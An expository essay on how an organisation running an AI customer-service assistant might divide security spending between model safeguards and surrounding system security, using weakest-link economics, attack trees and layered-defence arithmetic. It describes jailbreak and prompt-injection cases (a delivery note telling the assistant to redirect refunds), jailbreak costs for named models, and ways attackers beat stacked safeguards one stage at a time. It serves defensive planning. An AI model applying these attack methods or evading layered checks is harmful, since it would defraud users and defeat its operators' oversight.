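# Dividing safety effort between AI models and the systems around them

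## Model-level safeguards and the security of the surrounding system

An organisation that builds or deploys artificial intelligence can protect it in two places. The first is the model, the trained program that turns an input such as a typed question into an output such as an answer. The organisation can work on the model so that it refuses harmful requests and keeps to its instructions when someone tries to talk it out of them. The second is everything around the model, including servers, databases, passwords, software components and outside suppliers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as one or more models integrated with other components, such as a chat interface. Most products that people call "an AI" are systems by this definition. Money and staff time spent on the model can't be spent on the rest of the system, so someone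 has to decide how to divide them.

### One request, from login to log

Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-service assistant that can answer questions about orders, read the customer database and issue refunds. A customer whose kettle arrived cracked signs in with her password and types a complaint into the chat window, which sends it to the retailer's application programming interface (API), the address at which one program accepts requests from another. Application code there puts the retailer's standing instructions in front of her message and sends both to a language model hosted by an outside company. The model produces text that includes requests to use tools, first to look up the order and then to refund $38. The application code, not the model, carries out both steps by querying the database and sending a request to a payment company. The server then logs the conversation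 so that staff can check it if she complains again.

Only two of the protections on this path, refusal training and classifiers, are model-level safeguards, meaning that they change or filter what the model itself says or does. The model's developer does refusal training before the retailer gets the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence, describes two ways to do it: the developer trains the model to imitate sample answers that decline harmful requests, or trains it on pairs of answers in which the harmless one is labelled. The paper also cites evidence that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, which would help explain why people get round it. A classifier is a program that scores text for signs of harm. An input classifier checks the customer's message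 before it reaches the model, and an output classifier checks the model's reply before it reaches the customer.

System security covers the rest of the path. Access control at the login limits who can get in and whose orders they can see. Patching, the installation of corrected software versions, removes known faults from the web server and the application code. Network separation keeps the customer database out of reach of the open internet. Key management covers who holds the secret strings that identify the application to the payment company, and how often the retailer replaces them. Permission limits are enforced at the tools, so the refund service can reject any refund that is above $100 or for someone else's order, regardless of the model's output. Suppliers, especially the company that hosts the model, need to take the same care on their own premises.

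### What an attacker might try

The simplest way to rob this retailer is to bypass the model. Credentials, such as passwords and keys, prove identity to a computer. If an engineer leaves the payment key in a public code repository, anyone who finds it can order refunds without talking to the assistant. An attacker could also exploit a conventional flaw, a weakness known from ordinary software, such as an order page that shows a stranger's address to anyone who changes the number in the link. A fraudster can also skip the chat window and use a script to send ten thousand order numbers to the API. If the retailer had kept its own copy of a model on its own server, an intruder could copy the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, then run the assistant elsewhere and alter it, without the retailer's filters.

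Other attacks go through the model. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A customer might ask the assistant to play a swindler in a novel and so obtain a convincing fake letter from a bank. This customer is an authorised user, meaning someone who reaches the model by permitted means, whatever their purpose. Prompt injection works through material that the model reads. A dishonest courier might write in a delivery note that any assistant reading it should send the refund to a different card. When a customer innocently asks about her kettle, the model reads the note while looking up her order. It cannot reliably tell the courier's sentence from the retailer's instructions because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains, language models take in trusted and untrusted text in a single stream. Shah and colleagues also use "prompt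 injection" for cases where a user orders the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which the definitions above count as a jailbreak. A model's robustness is how well it keeps to its intended behaviour under either kind of attack.

### Measures that are hard to class

Shah and colleagues draw the best-known version of the distinction. They propose two lines of defence against misalignment, by which they mean an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. Model-level mitigations, chiefly better oversight and training, are meant to produce a model without harmful goals. If they fail, system-level security measures such as monitoring and access control limit the damage, roughly as a company would guard against an employee it cannot vouch for.

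For misuse by people, the same paper uses a different division, with training at the model level, classifiers and access limits at the system level, and protection of the weights as a separate class. OpenAI's *path to astra*, on the safeguards for one of its models, also refers to "system level safety classifiers". Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, put filters on the model side because they classify a defence by the information its decision rests on. A defence is model-level if that information is only the user's request and what the model represents or produces. It is system-level if the decision rests on facts outside the model, such as who wrote a document or who may issue refunds. Many real measures use both kinds of information.

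For spending decisions, it is more useful to classify measures by what they act on and whose skills improve them. A classifier is a model-level safeguard because it acts on the model's output, even though it runs as a separate program. Tool permissions count as system security because they apply regardless of what the model proposes. Account bans do too, since they block access without changing the model. Usage monitoring belongs partly to each category. Reading conversations for harmful content is a model-level safeguard because it needs the same tools and staff as a classifier, while watching logins and traffic for signs of intrusion is ordinary security work.

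| Measure | Class here | Class in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Model-level | Model-level |
| Input and output classifiers | Model-level | System-level |
| Monitoring of what users ask for | Model-level | System-level |
| Monitoring of logins and traffic | System security | System-level |
| Account bans | System security | System-level |
| Tool permissions | System security | System-level |
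| Protection of weights | System security | Separate class |

Even so, the line between model safeguards and system security is not clear. How well a ban works depends on how well the retailer knows whom to ban, and when the offence is a jailbreak, the retailer finds that out by reading conversations.

### What each side cannot see

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that each kind of information leaves something out. In their example, Ava asks an agent (a model that acts through tools) to update a customer record with the status given in a report by Ben. An identical report could come from someone who has no right to change that record. The two cases differ only in who wrote the report, and that fact lies outside the model. Any fixed rule based only on the report's words and the request must therefore treat both cases the same way, either allowing the unauthorized change or blocking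 the legitimate one.

The converse result is that permissions cannot be used to choose between two permitted actions. When the retailer's kettle customer asks for a refund, the refund service can check that she is signed in, that the order is hers and that the amount is under the limit, but its records don't show whether the kettle arrived cracked. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt note that their argument also holds where two cases differ only in whether the request is genuine. Their own system permits an action only if every person whose information influenced the action may perform it. It does not protect against an adversary who stays within permissions already granted.

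These results concern what can be guaranteed if the model may behave as badly as possible. They don't establish how much protection an imperfect measure provides. A filter that stops nineteen out of twenty poisoned delivery notes guarantees nothing, but it may still be the best use of safety effort. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities among others, argues firmly for treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the rules outside it. Its position on how to divide effort is milder. It calls efforts to improve robustness "insufficient on their own", but grants that model-level defences can substantially reduce successful attacks. It also lists engineering effort, slower performance and lost usefulness as possible drawbacks of system-level controls.

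### Safety and security

The division between model and system is different from the division between safety and security, though people often conflate them. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define safety as the avoidance of unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, and security as resilience against intentional attack. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption. But an adversary can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key to detect deliberate changes.

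Safety and security failures can each occur in the retailer's model or in the system around it. If the assistant tells a customer that a recalled heater is fine to use, that is a safety failure in the model, even with no attacker involved. A faulty database update that sends medicine to the wrong address is a safety failure outside the model. Security failures include jailbreaks, which target the model, and stolen payment keys, which compromise the surrounding system. Lin and colleagues describe how safety and security overlap: a breach can cause physical harm, as when someone hijacks a self-driving car, and a safety weakness can give attackers an opening. For example, an assistant that is too eager to please will also go along with dishonest customers' requests.

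Lin and colleagues want to keep the terms "safety" and "security" separate, and point out that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report counts malicious use under safety. The broad usage is better for deciding how to divide a budget. A customer whose address reaches a stalker suffers the same harm whether an open database leaked it or an AI assistant disclosed it, and the retailer wants its budget to prevent as much of that harm as possible.

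### Comparing the next unit of spending

Arguments over whether to protect the model or the system around it often depend on where the danger lies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts answered questions about 24 risks, including security vulnerabilities in AI systems. The panel assigned developers of general-purpose models high or primary responsibility for nearly all the risks. One participant, commenting on security vulnerabilities, objected that "the model is not where the vulnerability is". This expert placed it in the AI system and said the deployer must manage it, since "no system is expected to secure itself". Another participant placed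 the flaw in the model, which processes every prompt alike whether it comes from an administrator or a user, but proposed much the same remedy, writing that only external safeguards can help and that those also make mistakes.

The retailer cannot decide what to buy from either remark. A flaw in the model may be cheapest to fix in the refund service, and the reverse can also be true. The panel's ratings do not help much either, because Saeri and colleagues asked how severe the risks were and who should be responsible for them, not which mitigations work or what they cost. The panel did put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5 per cent under business as usual and at 12 per cent with "pragmatic" mitigations. But each expert may have imagined a different set of measures, and the researchers could not tell whether the risks with the larger falls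 in estimated probability were easier to reduce or had merely started higher.

The retailer needs to know the marginal return on each side, which is the expected loss avoided by the next unit of spending. L(m, s) is the loss it should expect in a year (probability times damage, summed over everything that could go wrong) when it spends m on model-level safeguards and s on system security. The marginal return is L(m, s) − L(m + 1, s) for model-level safeguards and L(m, s) − L(m, s + 1) for system security. The next unit should go to the side with the larger marginal return.

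Some invented figures show how far this can depart from a ranking of dangers. Say the retailer expects to lose $900,000 a year to people who manipulate the assistant into false refunds, and $200,000 a year through an administration page that runs on outdated software. Another $10,000 spent on the model's robustness would cut the refund losses by 3 per cent, or $27,000. The same sum spent on the page would cut its losses by 90 per cent, or $180,000, so the money should go to the page even though it is the smaller danger. After that, only $20,000 of loss remains there, and the next $10,000 should go to the model. According to Saeri and colleagues' summary, ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, instead recommends allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. That rule would send more than four-fifths of the budget to the assistant from the start.

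Actual returns are harder to measure, and the evidence on model-level safeguards is mixed. Shah and colleagues note that after a decade and more than 9,000 papers on attacks against image classifiers, anyone with full access to such a classifier can still find inputs that fool it. By contrast, the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports falling success rates for prompt injection. Attackers also respond to what defenders do. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models this as a game in which the defender commits to a level of discovery and repair, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. A repair here may be a filter, more safety training, a tool permission or a change to application logic, and its effect depends on how these measures work together.

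The comparison also depends on who is spending. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for models that customers rent over an API, sorts 50 defences by who can put them in place. Customers and the applications they build can deploy 20 of them alone. The other 30, including every cryptographic and hardware mechanism, require the model provider's involvement. The retailer cannot retrain a model it rents, so it must choose among measures such as its own filter, tighter refund limits and a patched server, while the provider has different options with different costs. For both of them, the benefit of additional effort on either the model or the surrounding system may depend on what protection the other already has. This depends on whether security is determined by the smallest of the separate efforts, their sum, or the largest.

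## How separate efforts combine: weakest link, total effort and best shot

These three possibilities come from the economics of public goods, such as flood protection, which benefit everyone in a community no matter who paid for them. Economists had usually taken the amount of a public good to be the sum of what people contribute, but in 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Brooks retells Hirshleifer's main example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. On a low-lying island called Anarchia, each resident builds a dyke along his own stretch of shore. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone, so the island's safety depends on its least diligent resident. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link case. In his best-shot case, the largest single contribution alone decides the outcome.

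The economist Hal Varian applied these ideas to computer systems, whose reliability often depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. His paper *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) illustrates the three cases with a city under attack. If all the builders strengthen one wall, the city's safety depends on the sum of their efforts (total effort). If the wall varies in height, safety depends on its lowest point (weakest link). If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, safety depends on that wall (best shot).

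*The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, illustrates the three cases with different types of war. In a siege where each family guards one stretch of the city wall, the city's fate depends on the laziest and most cowardly family. In single combat between champions, the outcome depends on the best knight. In a war of attrition, it depends on everyone's combined effort.

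### The single owner's problem

Write xₘ for the effort an organisation puts into its model and xₛ for the effort it puts into the system around the model. Together they produce a level of protection F:

- Weakest link: F = min(xₘ, xₛ), the smaller of the two efforts.
- Total effort: F = xₘ + xₛ.
- Best shot: F = max(xₘ, xₛ), the larger of the two efforts.

P(F) is the probability that the system holds. Varian assumes that P is increasing, so that more protection always helps, and concave, so that each further unit helps less than the one before. If V is the loss the owner suffers when the system fails, and a unit of effort costs cₘ on the model and cₛ on the system, the owner should choose the two efforts to maximise

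V·P(F) − cₘ·xₘ − cₛ·xₛ.

This is the same as minimising the expected loss V·(1 − P(F)) plus the money spent. The expected loss is L from the previous section, except that L took dollars as inputs and F takes units of effort.

In Varian's model, separate agents each choose the effort that suits them, and some do nothing because other agents' work protects them too, which economists call free riding. A retailer that sets both budgets has no free-rider problem. Its decision matches what Varian calls the social optimum, where a planner chooses both efforts to maximise P(F)·(v₁ + v₂) minus all costs. Here v₁ and v₂ are what a working system is worth to each agent, and the retailer replaces their sum with V.

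Under total effort, a unit of effort does the same good on either side, so the owner should buy all of it on the cheaper side and stop when the next unit is worth no more than it costs. This point is V·P′(F) = c, where P′ is the gain in probability per extra unit of F and c is the lower of the two unit costs. Best shot has the same solution because only the larger effort counts. Any money spent on the smaller effort is wasted, so the owner should again buy only on the cheaper side.

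Under weakest link, any effort beyond the smaller of the two is wasted, so the owner should make the two efforts equal. Increasing protection then requires an equal increase in effort on both sides, and the owner should stop when V·P′(x) = cₘ + cₛ.

Suppose that P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), so each unit of protection cuts the probability of failure to 37 per cent of what it was. Suppose also that a failure would cost the retailer $100,000, a unit of model effort costs $4,000 and a unit of system effort costs $1,000. In thousands of dollars, V = 100, cₘ = 4 and cₛ = 1. Since P′(x) = e^(−x), the total-effort condition is 100·e^(−x) = 1, which gives x = ln 100, or about 4.6. The retailer should spend about $4,600, all of it on the system, and accept a 1 per cent chance of failure. The answer is the same under best shot.

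Under weakest link the condition becomes 100·e^(−x) = 5, so x = ln 20, or about 3.0 on each side. The retailer should spend about $15,000 and accept a 5 per cent chance of failure. Varian shows that the best plan always leaves a higher chance of failure under weakest link than under total effort, because weakest link makes protection more expensive.

To put equal effort into the model and the systems around it, the retailer spends $12,000 of the $15,000 on the model, where effort is four times as expensive. Whether the weakest-link case favours moving money from model work to ordinary security depends on where the organisation starts.

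The answer also depends on how many parts can fail. Suppose "the system" is five components, such as the login page, the database and the payment keys, and a unit of effort costs $1,000 on each. If any one of them can let an attacker in, a unit of protection costs $9,000, with $4,000 going to the model and $5,000 to the components. The best effort level falls to ln(100/9), or 2.4, and the chance of failure rises to 9 per cent. The retailer should now do less work on the model, even though that work costs the same as before, because each unit of it is useful only if the retailer also pays for a unit on each of the five components.

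### Starting from uneven protection

Few organisations start from nothing. Suppose the retailer has already put 3 units of effort into the model and 1 into the system. The return on the next unit differs greatly under the three rules.

| Rule | Chance of failure now | Loss avoided by one more unit on the model (cost $4,000) | Loss avoided by one more unit on the system (cost $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
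| Weakest link | 36.8% | $0 | $23,300 |
| Total effort | 1.8% | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Best shot | 5.0% | $3,100 | $0 |

In the weakest-link case, more work on the model gains nothing, while the next unit of effort on the system returns about 23 times its cost. A second unit brings the system level with the model and avoids another $8,600 of expected loss. The retailer should stop there, because more effort on one side alone would gain nothing, and another unit on both would cost $5,000 to avoid $3,100 of expected loss.

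Under best shot, a large increase in effort can be worthwhile even when a single unit is not. In the table, a unit on the model costs more than it saves, and a unit on the system saves nothing. But if the retailer raised system effort from 1 to 4.6 units, it would spend $3,600 and avoid $4,000 in losses. The marginal return defined in the previous section doesn't reflect this gain, because system effort has no effect until it exceeds the model's 3 units.

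A retailer that does not know which rule applies can compare the costs of guessing wrong. Suppose it has spent nothing yet, assumes total effort and puts 4.6 units into the system alone. If the true rule is weakest link, F is zero and it loses the full $100,000. If it instead buys 3 units on each side and the true rule is total effort, it spends about $10,000 more than it needed to and gets a slightly lower chance of failure in return. The first loss is so large partly because the formula gives a side with zero effort no chance of holding. A rented model comes with its provider's refusal training, so the retailer is unlikely to start at zero. Still, when the rule is uncertain, the difference between these losses favours putting some effort into both sides.

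### Measuring both sides in the same unit

All of this assumes that 3 units of model effort and 1 unit of system effort are measured on the same scale. If one team has written ten thousand refusal examples and another has spent a month patching servers, nobody can say which effort is smaller. Comparing their budgets doesn't help, because a dollar may buy much more protection on one side than the other.

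One possible common unit is the attacker's cost, meaning what someone would have to spend to get past each side. On the system side, the idea is old. Anderson and Moore call the cost of finding a vulnerability "a reasonable proxy for software security", and mention banking standards that set a minimum cost for compromising a card terminal. They also describe two companies, iDefense and Tipping Point, that were buying newly discovered software flaws in 2006. Such a market could in principle put a price on security, but neither company published what it paid.

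*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) now provides comparable figures for models. It estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each of four leading models. They estimate that finding a universal jailbreak costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound on the cost for those two.

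The retailer can't directly compare $278 with the price of a break-in to its server. Timm and colleagues assume an attacker who already has their testing tools, and say that for anyone else the figures show relative difficulty, not an absolute price. The attacker's skill also matters. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 that experts put together. The tests also left out methods that adapt an attack to the target's responses, which are often more powerful but cost more to run.

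Another approach is to report how much harder a defence makes the attack. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of conversation, divides the average effort per attempt by the success rate to get the effort per successful jailbreak. If attackers use 20 queries per attempt and succeed one time in ten, a successful jailbreak takes 200 queries on average. Dividing this by the figure for the undefended model gives a ratio with no units, so researchers can compare tests that measure effort differently. The ratio doesn't solve the retailer's problem, though. A filter might make jailbreaks five times as expensive and a patch might do the same for break-ins, but if the original costs were $50 and $50,000, a break-in would still cost 1,000 times as much as a jailbreak.

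The weakest link also depends on the attacker. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, observed that "security" means little without the question "Secure from whom?" A persuasive fraudster who can't program may find the assistant easy to fool and the server out of reach, so the model is the weakest link. A professional intruder may find the reverse, which makes the system the weakest link. Attackers can also be short of time as well as money. Fila and Wideł (2019), in *Efficient attack–defense tree analysis using Pareto attribute domains*, point out that the cheapest attacks often take a long time, and argue that nobody can choose defences well by considering only cost or only time.

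A coarser scale avoids some of these difficulties. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes five security levels, each matched to the capacity of the attackers it should withstand. The levels apply to protecting the technical know-how behind AI models, and an earlier RAND framework did the same for model weights. If the retailer could grade its model and its system in this way, it could identify the weakest link, since level 2 is lower than level 4. It could not add the levels to measure total effort, because that requires a scale with equal steps, and two level-2 defences do not add up to a level-4 one.

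RAND also says that an organisation might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. This is consistent with the weakest-link rule, which requires equal effort only where the same loss depends on both defences. Weights and know-how are largely separate assets, so an owner can assign each its own V.

### Costs that rise and returns that don't fall

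The advice to put everything on the cheaper side under total effort depends on linear costs, meaning the tenth unit costs the same as the first. Security costs are rarely linear. Requiring a second login step for staff is cheap, but finding the last few flaws in old code is slow and expensive. Suppose model effort still costs $4,000 a unit, but the price of system effort starts at $1,000 a unit and rises by $2,000 with each unit bought. The retailer should then work on the system until the price there reaches $4,000, at 1.5 units, and buy the remaining 1.7 units on the model. Under weakest link, rising costs change how much protection is worth buying, but the two efforts should still be equal.

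The assumption that returns diminish also needs checking. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* offers some support for the exponential formula. If each round of testing has a probability of at least ε of finding a particular flaw, and every repair works and lasts, the chance that the flaw survives t rounds is at most (1 − ε)^t, which is no more than e^(−εt). Defining effort as x = εt gives the curve used above.

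But this result is for a single flaw. If a system has 100 independent flaws and fails when even one remains, the probability that it holds is (1 − e^(−x))^100. Raising effort from 2 to 3 takes that probability from almost nothing to 0.6 per cent, while raising it from 4 to 5 takes it from 16 to 51 per cent. Returns increase before they diminish, so an owner who judged the work by its early results might give up just before more effort would have made a large difference. Varian allows for this by assuming only that P is concave "at least in the relevant region".

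Repairs may not last, either, since further training can undo a model's earlier safety training. The same paper on defensive sufficiency considers models that accept ever longer inputs, which make new attacks possible. Testing and repair can eventually stop any given attack, but some other attack may always work. The protection gained from work on the model may therefore reach a limit that more spending can't raise.

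### Between the minimum and the sum

Varian remarks that many real systems mix the three cases, and Anderson and Moore give software as an example. Keeping a program free of flaws may depend on its most careless programmer, while finding flaws through testing depends on everyone's combined work. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, but more competent, programmers. The retailer's defences probably mix the cases too. Hours spent testing the assistant add up, but one leaked payment key can undo careful handling of all the others. The three cases don't cover everything. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds a "weakest target" game to describe attacks ranging from insider threats to aggressive worms.

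Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his original paper, gives a formula for cases between weakest link and total effort. He ranks the efforts from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. If all the weights are 1, this is total effort. If the smallest effort has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, it is weakest link. With two efforts, the smaller keeping its weight of 1, the formula becomes

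F = smaller effort + w × larger effort,

where w lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far strength on one side makes up for weakness on the other.

With the retailer's original costs, one more unit on both sides costs $5,000 and raises F by 1 + w. One more unit on the system alone, with nothing on the model, costs $1,000 and raises F by w. In thousands of dollars, each unit of protection therefore costs 5/(1 + w) under the balanced plan and 1/w under the system-only plan. These costs are equal at w = 1/4. The retailer should make the efforts equal if w is below 1/4 and put everything into the system if w is above it.

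The best budget changes abruptly at w = 1/4. At that point the retailer can buy 2.6 units on each side or 12.9 units on the system alone, and either plan costs $12,900 and leaves a 4 per cent chance of failure. Four-fifths of the money should go to the model if w is slightly lower, and none if it is slightly higher. Two careful analysts who disagree slightly about w could therefore recommend very different budgets. Near 1/4 the disagreement matters little, because the two plans cost almost the same for the same protection. It matters much more if one analyst thinks w is near 0 and the other thinks it is near 1.

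*Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) uses a smoother formula, which in its simplest version is F = (xₘ^ρ + xₛ^ρ)^(1/ρ). This gives the sum when ρ = 1, and approaches the minimum as ρ becomes very negative and the maximum as ρ becomes very large. At ρ = −1, with the same costs as before, the retailer should put twice as much effort into the system as into the model, which still means spending two-thirds of the money on the model. As ρ rises from −1 towards 1, the best division shifts gradually towards the system.

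In these calculations the owner takes the rule for combining efforts as fixed. Brooks objects to this assumption in the case of Anarchia. He imagines a square island that two people divide down the middle. The one who cares more about flooding can build a dyke along both the inner boundary and her own shore. This dyke is 50% longer than one along the shore alone, but it keeps her land dry however low her neighbour's dyke is, so the weakest-link rule no longer applies to her.

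A single owner can use the same method. If everything valuable stands on the western half, a dyke around that half is as long as three sides of the island, instead of four. The retailer's equivalent is a barrier inside its own system, such as the limits built into its refund service. If model effort can't be raised above 2 and the weakest-link rule holds, the chance of failure stays at 13.5 per cent or more, however much the retailer spends on its servers. The retailer can get below that only by changing the design so that a manipulated model can't cause the full loss on its own.

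## Alternative routes and successive layers: which model fits which harm

A limit inside the refund service helps because it can still stop a fraudster who has fooled the assistant. A stronger server password does nothing against that fraudster, who never tries to log in to the server. Both measures are system security, but the retailer can judge how much each helps against a particular harm only by looking at the routes to that harm and the layers on each route. Routes are alternative ways to cause the same harm, and layers are successive barriers on a single route. An attacker needs only one route but must get past every layer on it.

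Schneier's attack trees show both alternative routes and successive layers. The attacker's goal is the root, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. To open a safe, a burglar can pick the lock, cut through the metal or learn the combination, and these alternatives meet at an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires both listening in on the owner and getting the owner to say the numbers, so these two steps meet at an AND node. If every step has a price, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

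### Three routes to the same records

Suppose there are three independent routes to the retailer's customer records. In any year there is a 2 per cent chance that someone talks the assistant into revealing them, a 5 per cent chance that someone gets in with a stolen staff password, and a 30 per cent chance that someone breaks in through the old administration page. The records stay safe only if all three routes hold, so the chance of a breach is

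1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.30) = 34.8 per cent.

Halving the password risk lowers the chance of a breach to 33.1 per cent, while halving the risk from the administration page lowers it to 20.9 per cent. If the assistant never revealed a record to anyone, the chance would still be 33.5 per cent.

This is milder than the weakest-link rule, under which work on the password would gain nothing. The weakest-link rule fits an attacker who compares the routes and takes the easiest. *Security is a System Property* (2017) distinguishes this attacker, who wants one particular victim, from a phisher who takes whoever falls for the email. The 20.9 per cent figure is too optimistic against an attacker with a particular victim, because someone who finds the administration page closed may steal a password instead.

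Payment fraud in the UK followed this pattern. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops declined, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card rose sharply. Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, report that the banks had expected some of the improvement but not how quickly the fraudsters would move. In their model, a defender faces 25 possible threats and an attacker who always uses the cheapest one left open. A defender who is moderately unsure which threat is cheapest, and can buy protection only once, should buy 12 defences. If the defender can add more later, it should start with 9 and use the attacks that follow to decide where to add the rest. Attacks then occur in 6.1 per cent of rounds instead of 2.4, but the return on security spending rises from 31 to 53 per cent.

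In that example, an attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, so the defender can tolerate a few breaches and learn from them. The case for waiting is much weaker when the first breach can't be undone, as when someone copies a model's weights.

### What a second layer is worth

A dishonest refund request has to get past two layers, the assistant and the refund service's own checks. If the assistant misses 10 per cent of such requests, the checks miss 20 per cent, and the two fail independently, 2 per cent of the requests succeed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to multiply the miss rates, and states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Halving either miss rate would cut the share that succeeds to 1 per cent. The retailer should therefore halve whichever miss rate is cheaper to halve,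 even if that layer is already the stronger one.

But the two layers may fail on the same cases. If every request that gets past the assistant also gets past the refund service, 10 per cent get through and the second layer adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated.

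Most real pairs probably lie somewhere between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ that see the same input:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. For the retailer the square root comes to 0.12, so a correlation of only 0.25 raises the share of successful requests from 2 to 5 per cent. The total reaches 10 per cent at ρ = 2/3, the highest correlation that these two miss rates allow.

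The three rules for combining effort follow from these arrangements. Suppose x units of effort give a layer a miss rate of e^(−x). Two independent layers then have a combined miss rate of e^(−x₁) × e^(−x₂) = e^(−(x₁ + x₂)), which depends only on the sum of their efforts, so the rule is total effort. If everything that gets past the stronger layer also gets past the weaker one, only the stronger layer counts, and the rule is best shot. If the attacker can choose the route with the least effort behind it, the rule is weakest link. The single owner's best budget therefore depends on how the defences are arranged, which can differ between harms.

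### How often real layers fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested layers that check an agent's actions before it carries them out. The test included 560 actions that the layers should have blocked. One layer was a list of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4 per cent of these actions and one of the judges missed 10.5 per cent. Together they missed 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent would have missed 1.1 per cent together if their misses were independent, but they missed 5.2 per cent. Using judges from different vendors helped little.

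The judges are classifiers, which makes them model-level safeguards, while the rules work much like tool permissions. A retailer that already has one AI filter may therefore gain more from adding a different kind of control than from adding a second filter. Yang also counted the cases that three judges missed but the rules or a fourth judge caught. If referring an action to a human counts as a miss, the rules caught 86 additional cases and a fourth judge caught 22, summed over the four possible trios. If a referral counts as a catch, the totals are 31 and 21.

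A layer can fail independently of the others and still miss many cases. The rules missed 52.9 per cent of a set of cloud-computing actions that they did not cover well. Extra rules for that area cut the rule layer's overall miss rate by a fifth but did not improve the stack's, because the judges were already catching those cases. The samples are too small to prove that the rules and judges fail independently. The layers were also not tested against anyone trying to beat them, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

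Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around an open model against attackers who adapt. Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, multiplying the safeguards' separately measured miss rates understated the share of attacks that got through the whole stack. The strength of the best safeguard also depended on the kind of attack, so a miss rate measured against one attacker may not hold for another.

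Attackers need fewer tries if they can learn which layer stopped them. Suppose one layer misses 10 per cent of attacks and a second, independent layer misses 20 per cent. Attackers who can't tell which layer stopped them succeed once in 50 tries on average. Attackers who can find a way past the first layer, and reuse it while working on the second, need about 10 tries for the first and 5 for the second, or 15 in all. The numbers of tries are added, like the costs at Schneier's AND node, instead of multiplied. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite an attack by McKenzie and colleagues that defeated a safeguard pipeline one stage at a time.

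Using the same AI on both sides can also undo the benefit of having two kinds of control. A retailer might use one model to write, review and test the code for its refund limits. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that a blind spot in the model would then appear at every stage. It cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 problems, in which a majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on a July 2026 intrusion by the company's own agents, also calls for controls that are independent as well as overlapping.

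More layers also mean more false alarms. As Yang points out, any one layer can raise one, so false alarms combine as alternative routes do. Two independent checks that each turn away 5 per cent of honest customers will together turn away almost 10 per cent.

### Is a system only as secure as its weakest link?

Probably the best-known claim in computer security is that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) applies this to groups of AI agents that share information, where one agent that accepts a falsehood can pass it on to the rest. Bradner (1999) reported in *Stronger than the weakest link* that a US National Research Council study had challenged the claim.

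Hoepman, in *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, rejects the saying that security is only as strong as its weakest link, because properly designed systems are not chains. A house may have locks on all its doors and windows and a burglar alarm. An intruder who breaks the weakest lock still has to deal with the alarm, so the house is as secure as that lock and the alarm combined. Hoepman also gives the example of payment cards that store money on a chip. A thief who cracks one can add money to it, but only benefits for a short time, because the transaction records will show that something is wrong and shops will then refuse the card. Hoepman suggests thinking of security as a wall that people shoot at, where most single holes are too small to crawl through.

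The house in this example has both routes and layers. Its doors and windows are routes, and a burglar who can compare them will choose the weakest, so the saying applies to them. The alarm is a layer that protects the house because it covers every way in.

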